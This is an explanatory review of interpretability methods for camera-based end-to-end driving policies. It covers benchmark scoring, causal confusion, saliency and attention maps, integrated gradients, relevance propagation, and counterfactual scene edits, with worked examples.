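# Interpretability methods for end-to-end learned driving policies

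## Learned driving policies and why their decisions are hard to trace

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that maps sensor input, usually camera images, to a planned path or a control command for a car. Engineers collect examples of driving, choose a network and a training objective, and let the training procedure set the network's parameters, without writing rules for the steps between input and output. Early policies had a few hundred thousand parameters, and some current ones have billions. No parameter is labeled "pedestrian" or "red light". If the car brakes on an empty road, its engineers can have a record of every number the network computed and still not know why it braked. Interpretability methods try to use those numbers to explain such decisions.

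### Inputs, outputs and the stages in between

A typical current policy receives images from several cameras together with its ego status, meaning the car's speed, acceleration and route command ("left", "straight" or "right"). It outputs a trajectory, the sequence of positions it plans for the car. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025), the trajectory covers the next four seconds, and a conventional controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow it. Other policies output the control command directly. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu et al., 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, reports no clear difference in performance between the two kinds of output.

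The older way to build a self-driving car is modular, with separate programs for detecting objects, locating the car on a map, planning and control. Stanley, the car that won a 2005 desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had about thirty such modules in six layers. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020), the main advantage of this arrangement is that an engineer can find the module at fault after a malfunction. If the car hit a cyclist, for example, the engineer can check whether the detector's output contains a cyclist. Engineers can also test the detector on labelled images before connecting it to a planner.

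Many researchers gave up modular designs because whatever a module leaves out of its output is lost to every later module. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street a child may follow it and the car should slow down, while on a motorway hard braking may be more dangerous than hitting the ball. A modular system handles this only if the perception engineers thought to make balls a detectable object and the control engineers thought to weigh them by context. An end-to-end policy can in principle learn such cues without anyone listing them, even the reflected headlights of a hidden car at night. This also makes the policy hard to inspect, since it may learn cues that nobody would have approved.

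Chen and colleagues point out that many end-to-end policies have recognisable perception and planning parts and can output detected objects or a map along the way. A modular system passes boxes and labels between its parts, whereas an end-to-end policy passes activations (the numbers a layer of the network produces for a given input), and training adjusts all its parts together. The list of detected objects may therefore not be what the policy uses to plan its trajectory.

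Some interpretability experiments avoid part of this difficulty by studying learned planners that receive a list of objects with their positions and speeds instead of sensor data. These inputs are already labeled, so the results provide little evidence about how a camera-based policy represents a pedestrian.

### How policies learn, and the main designs

Most policies learn by imitation, in which a network trains on recordings of a human or automated expert until its output matches what the expert did in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, the network instead tries actions and receives a numerical reward, for progress or for avoiding collisions, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Researchers do nearly all reinforcement learning in simulation because trying bad actions on real roads is dangerous. Neither method specifies which features of the scene justify an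 action.

The idea dates from the late 1980s, when a small network called ALVINN steered a vehicle on public roads. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, revived it at NVIDIA with a nine-layer network of about 250,000 parameters. The network took in one image from a front-facing camera and output one number, the inverse of the turning radius. The team had collected about 72 hours of driving, and trained the network on the portions where the driver kept to a lane. They expected the five convolutional layers to extract features from the image and the last three layers to act as a steering controller, but acknowledged that they could not cleanly separate the two functions because the whole network was trained at once.

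Later designs added sensors. *TransFuser* (2022) uses a transformer, an architecture whose attention layers let each part of the input use information from every other part, to combine a camera image with a lidar point cloud (distances measured by a laser scanner). *TransFuser* outputs a series of waypoints in bird's-eye view, a top-down frame of reference around the car. Many policies also convert their internal features to bird's-eye view, because data from different sensors line up there and distances are easy to compare.

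A trajectory scorer rates each candidate in a fixed vocabulary of trajectories against the current scene and drives the best one. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) describes the usual parts: an image network, a transformer that relates each candidate to the image, and several scoring heads, small output layers that each predict one rule-based measure, such as whether the candidate leads to a collision. The vocabularies are large; the scorer in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) trains on 16,384 candidates and runs on 8,192. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) splits trajectories into a path and a speed profile, scores those separately, and rescores only the most promising combinations. Scorers are somewhat easier to interpret than other policies because an engineer can see that the network rejected a candidate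 over a predicted collision, but the engineer still can't see what in the image led to that prediction.

The most recent family is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images, can write text about them, and outputs a trajectory or control command. Developers usually start from a general vision-language model and add a part for driving. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), for example, builds on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model of roughly three billion parameters, and specialises a copy of some of its layers for motion. Some VLAs also give a written reason for their action, but that reason may not be what produced the action.

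### How researchers score driving

The simplest score compares the planned trajectory with the one the expert drove. If $\hat{w}_t$ is the planned position at step $t$ and $w_t$ the recorded one, the average displacement error over $T$ steps is

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{w}_t - w_t \rVert_2 .$$

This is an open-loop test. It compares planned trajectories with a recording, so the policy's actions never affect its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the car moves as the policy directs and the simulator draws the scene from the new position, so small errors can build up.

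CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, supplies the standard closed-loop measure. The driving score for route $i$ is $R_i P_i$, where $R_i$ is the percentage of the route the car completed and $P_i$ a penalty between 0 and 1. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* the penalty is a product,

$$P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

with $n_j$ the number of infractions of type $j$ and $p_j$ a factor of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. Entrants found a way to exploit this. Suppose a policy hits four vehicles, evenly spaced along a route. Driving to the end earns $100 \times 0.6^4 \approx 13$ points, while stopping halfway, after two collisions, earns $50 \times 0.6^2 = 18$. In March 2025 CARLA changed the formula to discourage such early stopping. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new penalty as

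$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where a vehicle collision has the coefficient $c_j = 0.70$. The same policy now earns about 26 points for finishing and 21 for stopping halfway.

Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Bench2Drive, a popular set of 220 short CARLA routes, keeps the product form, but papers describe its penalties differently. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that Bench2Drive leaves slow driving out of the driving score, whereas *SafeDrive* (2026) lists a 0.70 factor for it. The score of the policy Hydra-NeXt rises from 65.89 with the slow-driving penalty to 73.86 under the Bench2Drive protocol, which drops the penalty and also relaxes the time limit.

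The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) belongs to NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recordings of real drives. It takes the planned trajectory, simulates the car following it for four seconds, and checks the result against a list of rules:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \prod_{m \in \text{penalties}} s_m \;\times\; \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} w_m}.$$

| Sub-score $s_m$ | Role | Weight $w_m$ | Possible values |
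|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | penalty | – | 0, ½, 1 |
| Drivable area compliance | penalty | – | 0, 1 |
| Driving direction compliance | penalty | – | 0, ½, 1 |
| Traffic light compliance | penalty | – | 0, 1 |
| Ego progress | averaged | 5 | 0 to 1 |
| Time to collision | averaged | 5 | 0, 1 |
| Lane keeping | averaged | 2 | 0, 1 |
| History comfort | averaged | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Extended comfort | averaged | 2 | 0, 1 |

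A trajectory that breaks no rule, makes 80% progress and fails only extended comfort gets $(5 \times 0.8 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 0)/16 \approx 0.81$. If it also leaves the drivable area, it gets zero. As *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains, a policy can trade comfort against progress but cannot make up for a serious violation. Cao and colleagues add a filter that removes the penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, for instance by crossing into the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Benchmarks apply the formula to each scene and then average the results, so multiplying the average sub-scores in a results table does not reproduce the total. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns of this for PDMS, the simpler score that EPDMS was developed from.

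Displacement error is a poor measure of driving ability, since a network that sees only ego status can do well on it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven policies and report a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, which is far from significant. (The seven pairs they print give about −0.14, which is also weak.) Across eight policies, they found a correlation of 0.90 between PDMS and driving score. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the policies come from different papers with different training data.

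### Braking because the brake light is on

All these scores measure what the policy did, but a policy can do the right thing for a reason that will make it fail later. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images showing the windscreen and the dashboard, while the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network that receives the unmasked images learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings almost perfectly, but the network drives badly on the road because the light only comes on after somebody has braked.

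Suppose the recordings run at ten frames a second and the driver brakes for three seconds as a pedestrian steps out. The brake light is on in perhaps 29 of the 30 braking frames. A policy that brakes only when the brake light is on gets those 29 right and misses only the first, so its average error on the recording is tiny. But when the policy is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes.

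De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though most later authors call it causal confusion. The light is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data without being a reason for it. In their notation, the expert's action $A^t$ depends on only some parts of the state $X^t$, but the previous state and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influence all of $X^t$ and so correlate even the irrelevant parts with $A^t$. Imitation fits $p(A^t \mid X^t)$, what the expert tends to do when the light happens to be on, but safe driving requires $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$, what the expert would do if someone else switched the light on. The expert would ignore it. The recordings don't reveal the difference between the two quantities, but it appears when someone intervenes.

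The dashboard story is a thought experiment, so the same authors looked for evidence in simple control tasks and Atari games. They added the previous action to the network's input, which in the games meant showing it as a symbol on the screen. In Pong, the network with this extra information predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse. They also reproduce driving results by another team (led by a different Wang), which trained policies on overhead images in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without the car's past positions. The policy with the history had better validation perplexity (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove worse, with 6.49 ± 5.72 collisions against 3.38 ± 2.55. This pattern is what causal confusion predicts, but it isn't proof, because the collision counts varied widely and nobody edited the history to check which part of it the policy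 relied on.

Real policies can learn a shortcut from their own speed, even without a dashboard light. Chen and colleagues describe a car waiting at a red light. For many frames its speed is zero and the correct action is to brake, so "brake when stationary" fits the data nearly as well as "brake at red". The two rules call for different actions only when the light turns green. Designers often respond by withholding information, for instance by giving the policy a single frame. This removes the shortcut, but also useful evidence about how other cars are moving. It would be better to know which rule a given policy has learned.

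A closed-loop test can expose a policy that relies on a spurious correlation only if the correlation fails on at least one test route. Even then, the test produces a low score without identifying the cause.

### What an explanation is for

The policy that brakes for the dashboard light also shows why two jobs that people often lump together under interpretability need different evidence.

Debugging starts after a failure, such as the car hitting a pedestrian, when an engineer wants to find the cause and fix it. An explanation only has to suggest where to look. If it points to the dashboard, the engineer masks the dashboard, retrains the policy, and reruns the scene. A wrong hint wastes some time, but the rerun shows that it was wrong.

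Validating a policy requires grounds to believe that it will, for example, brake for pedestrians on roads and in weather outside the test set. A hundred explanations that each point to a pedestrian do not establish this, since the policy may rely on something else in the next scene. There is also no crash to rerun, so a wrong explanation can go uncorrected until the car is on the road. An explanation method may therefore be good for debugging but nearly useless for validation, and a few convincing examples in a paper support at most its use for debugging.

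In both jobs the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. A plausible explanation only has to sound right to the reader. If the confused policy had come with the explanation "braking for the pedestrian", passengers would probably have accepted it, even though it was false. People judge plausibility by comparing an explanation with their own reasons for braking, and this comparison hides any shortcut the policy used. Chen and colleagues list public acceptance among the purposes of interpretability, next to debugging and performance guarantees. That purpose calls for caution, because a plausible but false explanation can also win public acceptance.

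Researchers can apply an interpretability method to a policy after training or build it into the policy from the start. Methods applied after training work on existing networks and leave the driving unchanged, but their output is a hypothesis about the network that must be tested separately. Built-in explanations, such as having the policy also output the objects it detects, are not automatically more reliable. Chen and colleagues note that most policies with such extra outputs treat them as auxiliary tasks with no explicit effect on the driving decision. Such a policy could correctly detect a pedestrian but brake because of a traffic light.

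In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues examined what their trained steering network had learned by displaying the activations of its first two layers. The activations clearly showed the outline of the road for a photograph of an unpaved road, but mostly noise for a photograph of a forest. They concluded that the network had learned to detect useful road features with steering angles as its only training signal. The activations show that the outline is present in the early layers, but not whether the later layers use it to steer. Testing that would have required altering the outline and observing the effect on steering.

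## Saliency and attention maps

Saliency maps are meant to show which parts of the scene a network uses to steer, which NVIDIA's activation images of 2016 could not do. A saliency map gives each pixel of the camera image a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to one output of the network, and displays the scores as a heat map over the image.

The engineer first has to choose which output to explain, and different choices can produce different maps of the same scene. A network that only steers has just one output. For a policy that plans a trajectory, the engineer might choose the planned position two seconds ahead, and for a trajectory scorer, the score of the winning candidate.

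### Gradients and the two-cue problem

The simplest map uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented such maps for image classifiers. If $f(x)$ is the chosen output and $x_i$ the value of pixel $i$, the score is

$$S_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right| .$$

A single backward pass through the network, as used in training, computes the scores of all pixels. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value.

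A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and this can be zero even for a decisive cue. Suppose a policy brakes according to

$$b = \min(1,\; r + s),$$

where $r$ is 1 if there is a red light, $s$ is 1 if there is a stopped car ahead, and $b = 1$ means full braking. With both cues present, $r + s = 2$ and the braking has levelled off at 1. Dimming the red light slightly changes nothing, and neither does fading the stopped car. Both gradients are zero, so the map is blank although the car is braking for two good reasons. Removing one cue completely doesn't help either, because the other still produces full braking. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use the same two-input network, without the driving labels, to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal share this blind spot.

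Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any cue, often a black image. It moves in a straight line from baseline to input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

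In the braking example the baseline is $r = s = 0$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input, both cues have the value $\alpha$ and the braking is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each cue is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5 and each cue gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the braking at the input and at the baseline. The scores add up to this difference in general, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. On a real network the integral becomes a sum over sample points, and they report needing between 20 and 300 evaluations.

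The result depends on the baseline. If the red light is already on in the baseline ($r = 1$, $s = 0$), the braking is 1 at both the baseline and the input, and each cue gets zero. These scores are correct, but they measure only what the stopped car added once the light was red. In images, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ means that a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline whatever the network does with it, which is a problem if the obstacle is a black car. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero. For a classifier, such an output means that the network recognises nothing, but for a steering network it means driving straight ahead, which is as much a decision as turning.

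### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the value of the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $R_k$ the relevance that $k$ has already received, then

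$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k .$$

A neuron that supplied 70% of the input to $k$ receives 70% of $k$'s relevance. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$. The rule is undefined if the denominator is zero. A common fix is to add a constant $\varepsilon$ of the same sign to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies this fix to tissue images.

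Sundararajan and colleagues object that the scores can depend on how a network is wired, even when the wiring doesn't affect its behaviour. For example, two networks can follow the braking rule identically in every scene while the cues get different scores. The first network has a single hidden unit, $h = \max(0, 1 - r - s)$, and the output $b = 1 - h$. When both cues are present, $h$ is zero, so once the $\varepsilon$ fix has dealt with the zero denominator, no relevance reaches the cues and each scores zero. The second network has two hidden units, $u = \max(0, r + s)$ and $v = \max(0, r + s - 1)$, and the output $b = u - v$. With both cues present, $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, so $u$ receives a relevance of 2 and $v$ a relevance of −1. Each cue receives 1 from $u$ and −0.5 from $v$, for a total of 0.5.

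The outcome also depends on the convention for handling constants inside the units. If they are also assigned shares of the relevance, the cues score zero in both networks and the constants receive all the relevance. This agrees with Shrikumar and colleagues' remark that the original rules, without fixes for numerical stability, are equivalent to gradient × input up to a scaling factor.

Integrated gradients avoid the problem because they depend only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that accumulate gradients along a single path, theirs is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The proof does not settle which explanation is right because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

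Attribution methods can divide credit differently for the same output, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. Suppose a policy drives at the lower of two speeds, one allowed by the bend and the other by the car ahead, and these are 1 and 3 in some unit. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the bend because it sets the lower limit. Another method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all possible orders, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

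### VisualBackProp

NVIDIA's engineers wanted a map they could watch in the test car while it drove. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, built one without using gradients at all. Deep convolutional layers mostly retain what matters for the task, but at low resolution, while shallow layers have fine detail along with much that is irrelevant. The method combines them, using the activations from the ordinary forward pass:

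1. In each convolutional layer, average the feature maps (the grids of activations, one for each filter) into a single map.
2. Scale up the averaged map of the deepest layer to the size of the layer before it. This step uses a deconvolution, which spreads each value over the area that the layer's filter covered, with all weights set to 1.
3. Multiply the result, point by point, by the averaged map of that earlier layer.
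4. Scale up the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until the mask has the size of the input image. Then rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1.

Multiplying the values across layers keeps a region bright only if every layer responded to it. For instance, if a deep cell has the value 0.5 and covers four shallow cells with the values 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0, the products are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.

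Computing one mask took 2.0 milliseconds on average, against 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation on the same graphics card. The team judged the two methods' maps very similar, but only by eye, and noted that no standard measure of map quality existed. They trained networks to steer on about 190,000 camera images from a public Udacity dataset and examined the masks for test images. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left lane marking disappeared and the bright region moved to the right marking. On a sharp turn with a large steering error, the mask highlighted a poor cue. Both observations could help an engineer debug the network.

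The masks have a weakness that is easy to miss. Bojarski and colleagues define a pixel's true contribution by adding up all paths from the pixel $X$ to the last convolutional layer:

$$\phi(X) = \gamma(X) \sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P} \frac{a_e}{a_e + b_e}\, w_e ,$$

where $\gamma(X)$ is the pixel's value, $P$ a path, $e$ a connection on it, $w_e$ the weight of that connection, and $a_e$ and $b_e$ the activation and bias of the neuron it leads to. They prove that VisualBackProp computes, up to a constant factor,

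$$\phi_{\text{VBP}}(X) = \gamma(X) \sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P} a_e .$$

The weights and their signs no longer appear in the formula. The team argues that this matters little when filters are small. But both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer, and the network computes its steering command in the fully connected layers that follow. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) therefore objects that the method can hardly claim to find the regions that contribute to the output.

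### Early tests on driving networks

Three studies published between 2017 and 2020 did more than display saliency or attention maps for driving networks. They are now mainly of historical interest because their networks were far smaller than current policies, and two of the three controlled only steering. However, later work still faces the problems they encountered.

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski et al., 2017) applied VisualBackProp to NVIDIA's steering network, by then named PilotNet. The masks highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On a street without markings they highlighted parked cars, and elsewhere they highlighted roadside grass. To check that these regions controlled the steering, Bojarski and colleagues selected all pixels above a brightness threshold in the mask and widened the regions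 by 30 pixels. They then shifted the highlighted regions, the background, or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in steering output over 200 images. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

This is better evidence than the masks themselves because the test changes the input and measures the actual output. It also partly answers the complaint about the ignored layers. However, the team chose the 30 pixels by trial, did not report how much of the image the widened regions covered, and did not try the same test on equally large regions chosen another way. Lane markings and road edges are sharp edges in the image, so a plain edge detector that uses no information about the network might also have passed. The test supports the claim that PilotNet steers by things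 in the highlighted regions, at least in the typical image, but it provides little evidence that VisualBackProp was needed to find them.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the map into the network. Their convolutional layers turned each image into a grid of 10 × 20 locations with a list of 64 features $x_i$ at each. A small additional layer, $f_{\text{attn}}$, then computed a weight for every location from its features and the network's memory $h$ of earlier frames:

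$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp f_{\text{attn}}(x_i, h)}{\sum_j \exp f_{\text{attn}}(x_j, h)} .$$

The network gives each image location a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each location's features by its weight before computing the steering command, so a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing directly. The weights form an attention map when enlarged to the size of the image.

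Kim and Canny did not take the map at face value. An attention layer has to let through everything that might matter, they argue, including trees in places where road signs often stand, and the later layers may then ignore it. They therefore sampled 500 points from the map over a series of frames, grouped nearby points into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time in the camera image, and measured how much the steering prediction worsened. They dropped blobs that made no difference. More than half of the attended regions failed this test in both datasets for which they report it:

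| Recordings | Steering error without attention | Steering error with attention | Blobs without effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.54° | 2.44–2.56° | 62% |
| Hyundai research centre | 1.27° | 1.18–1.25° | 58% |
| Udacity | 4.12° | 4.15–4.19° | – |

The errors are averages over test recordings, and the ranges cover three settings of the attention layer. Adding attention caused practically no loss of accuracy in this open-loop test. The figures for blobs without effect are less reliable, because blacking out one blob at a time can miss redundant causes, as in the two-cue example. If either the left or the right lane marking is enough for steering on its own, removing one changes little, and the filter discards both. Some of the 62% may therefore be real causes.

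In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) tried to make attention more selective in ChauffeurNet, a Waymo planner. Instead of camera images, ChauffeurNet receives a top-down drawing of the road map, the traffic lights and the objects detected by a separate perception system. When they added ordinary attention to it, the attention maps were vague, highlighting everything potentially relevant, and the planned positions became less accurate.

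Kim and Bansal compressed the attention-weighted features into a single short vector, which forces the network to select what information to pass on. Dense information such as lane geometry is hard to compress, so they sent it to the planner through a separate branch. The resulting attention maps highlighted a few things, such as a stop sign or the vehicle ahead, and displacement errors were slightly lower than in the original ChauffeurNet. When they deleted the vehicles from one scene, the attention moved to a stop sign. In other scenes, the map omitted oncoming lanes at an intersection. They could not tell whether the planner had failed to consider those lanes or had considered them without the map showing it. The separate branch makes this harder to determine because the information it carries influences the trajectory without appearing in the map.

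### Objections and replies

The best-known objection comes from a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. Replacing the parameters of a network's later layers with random numbers makes its outputs meaningless, so a map that explains those outputs should change. According to *When Explanations Lie* (2019), the maps from two popular methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, did not. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. The maps still looked convincing because they traced objects in the image, but they gave no information about the decision. VisualBackProp has the same problem with PilotNet's last layers. Its masks use only the convolutional layers, so randomising the layers that compute the steering would leave the masks unchanged.

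Failing this check counts against particular saliency methods, not the whole family. Some resemblance between the maps is also reasonable, since a network with random later layers still receives the same edges from its early layers. But passing the check isn't strong evidence for a map. A gradient can pass because it depends on every layer between the pixel and the output, yet in the two-cue example it misses both reasons for braking.

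In his talk *Explaining vision-based driving models*, the Valeo researcher Zablocki (2025) cites Adebayo and colleagues for the statement that saliency maps are "not always faithful to the model". His closing table lists input attribution as not faithful, without qualification, and rates its interpretability as low. This unqualified claim goes further than the evidence he cites, and the talk presents no new test on a driving policy.

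Even with a faithful method, a map that highlights a billboard when the car brakes is hard to interpret, because either the policy has learned to brake for billboards or the map is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues considered checking maps by altering the highlighted pixels, but the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the output. They found no empirical test that could separate a model's errors from those of the attribution method or from artefacts of the altered image, so they turned to axioms. The same problem applies to Kim and Canny's blacked-out blobs and, to a lesser degree, to the shifted road markings in the PilotNet test.

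Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a driving policy's output. Kim and Canny argue that they do, because the network uses the weights in its computation and so suppresses regions with low weights. However, their own filtering showed that many high-weight regions had no measurable effect on the output. Low weights are therefore more informative than high ones, provided that information from the image cannot reach the output by another route. Kim and Bansal criticise an earlier object-based attention model because it also received the whole scene as a separate input, which might undermine a causal interpretation of its attention. In a transformer with many attention layers, such as *TransFuser*, the weights of any one layer show only part of how information from the image reaches the output.

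Maps over pixels can't show the influence of other inputs. If a policy has learned the shortcut "brake when stationary", the cause is in the ego status, which includes the car's speed. The maps will still highlight something in the image, because attention weights add up to 1 over the image and VisualBackProp rescales each mask to between 0 and 1. If they highlight a red light, the engineer will see a sensible reason for braking that played no part in the decision. Integrated gradients can include speed as an input, but this helps only if the engineer thinks to add it and picks a suitable baseline.

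Even a perfect saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced the policy, not how the policy interpreted them. Discussing Kim and Canny's work, *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) remarks that a heat map may not satisfy a developer of the driving system. In the PilotNet images, for example, Bojarski and colleagues read the parked cars as markers for the edge of the road, but the mask would look the same if the network treated them as obstacles. The two interpretations predict different behaviour when a car is parked far out in the lane.

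The highlighted location can be enough for debugging, as with the dashboard light. To decide between two interpretations of the same parked car, the engineer has to edit the scene and see how the steering responds, or trace the relevance through individual features inside the network, such as those of a sparse autoencoder.

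## Editing the scene and rerunning the policy

Editing the image can distinguish between the two interpretations of the parked car. Suppose an engineer replaces the car in the camera image with a painted edge line in the same place. A network that used the car to find the edge of the road should steer much as before, while a network that was avoiding an obstacle should steer closer to the line. The edited image is called a counterfactual, which means an image changed in one respect to see whether the output changes.

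The most common edit removes an object:

1. Run an object detector on the camera image and choose one object.
2. Outline the object pixel by pixel to get a mask.
3. Fill the masked area with plausible background, using an image generator. This step is called inpainting.
4. Run the policy on the original and the edited image, with all other inputs unchanged.
5. Measure the distance between the two planned trajectories.

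Many policies sample their trajectories at random, so the comparison uses the mean of $K$ samples. Let $\bar{p}_t$ be the mean planned position at step $t$ for the original image and $\bar{p}_t^{(-i)}$ the mean after removing object $i$. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, define the object's effect as the average deviation over $T$ steps,

$$\text{AD}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert \bar{p}_t^{(-i)} - \bar{p}_t \big\rVert_2 ,$$

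and also report the final deviation (FD), which is the distance at the last step alone. The formula looks like the displacement error used for scoring, but the reference is the policy's own trajectory instead of the human driver's. A large value means that the edit changed the plan, for better or worse.

Editing the scene and rerunning the policy requires no access to the network's parameters. Researchers also edit images to test sparse autoencoder features, and remove objects to test the reasons a vision-language-action (VLA) model writes for its actions.

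### Fog, rain and blur

The earliest systematic edits changed things that should not affect steering. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) altered camera images for three steering networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a Udacity competition. The edits changed brightness and contrast, blurred, shifted and rotated the images, and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters.

Nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every altered image, so the team checked a relation between outputs instead. Software testers call this a metamorphic relation. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form for a program $p$ as

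$$p(f_I(x)) = f_O(p(x)),$$

where $f_I$ changes the input and $f_O$ is the matching change in the output. A program that computes sines, for example, must satisfy $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$. For added fog, $f_O$ changes nothing, because the steering angle should stay the same.

Exact equality would be too strict, since a car can safely tolerate small variations. Tian and colleagues therefore accepted an altered image if

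$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda\, \text{MSE}_{\text{orig}},$$

where $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human driver's angle, $\theta_{ti}$ the network's angle for the altered image, and $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ the mean squared error on unaltered images. One consequence is that a less accurate network gets a wider tolerance.

With $\lambda = 5$, they counted 6,339 violations, of which 4,448 came from fog and 741 from rain. One network, Rambo, produced 4,112 of the fog violations, and another, Chauffeur, produced 650 of the rain violations. Raising the tolerance $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduces the fog count from 9,018 to 2,801 and the rain count from 6,133 to 63. They checked the violations by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms. They then retrained the third network, Epoch, with some of the foggy and rainy images, and its error on the remaining ones fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and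 from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain.

These tests are useful for debugging but explain little. A violation shows that the fog filter disrupted the steering, but not which cue the fog hid. A network that ignored the camera would give the same angle with and without fog, and so satisfy the exact relation.

### Searching for the edit that flips a decision

DeepTest uses edits chosen by hand, whereas a generative counterfactual method searches for the smallest realistic change to the scene that changes the network's decision. If the search turns a red light green and the decision changes from "stop" to "go", the decision depended on the light's colour.

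The search can't simply adjust pixels, because changes too small for people to see are often enough to flip a network's output. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, since both are small changes that alter the output. They argue that the two differ in whether the change has a meaning for people.

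Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, therefore restrict the search to images that a generator can produce. A first network divides the image $x^I$ into regions such as road, car and traffic light, which gives a layout $S^I$. An encoder then describes the appearance of each class of region with a code, and together the codes form $z^I$. The generator $G$ can rebuild the image from layout and codes. To explain a decision model $M$, the method looks for new codes $z$ that minimise

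$$L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(G(S^I, z)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_c \lVert z^I_c - z_c \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $y$ is the opposite decision and $c$ runs over the classes. The first term is small when the model decides $y$, and the second keeps the appearance close to the original. The layout is fixed, so a car can change colour or switch off its brake lights, but it can't move or disappear.

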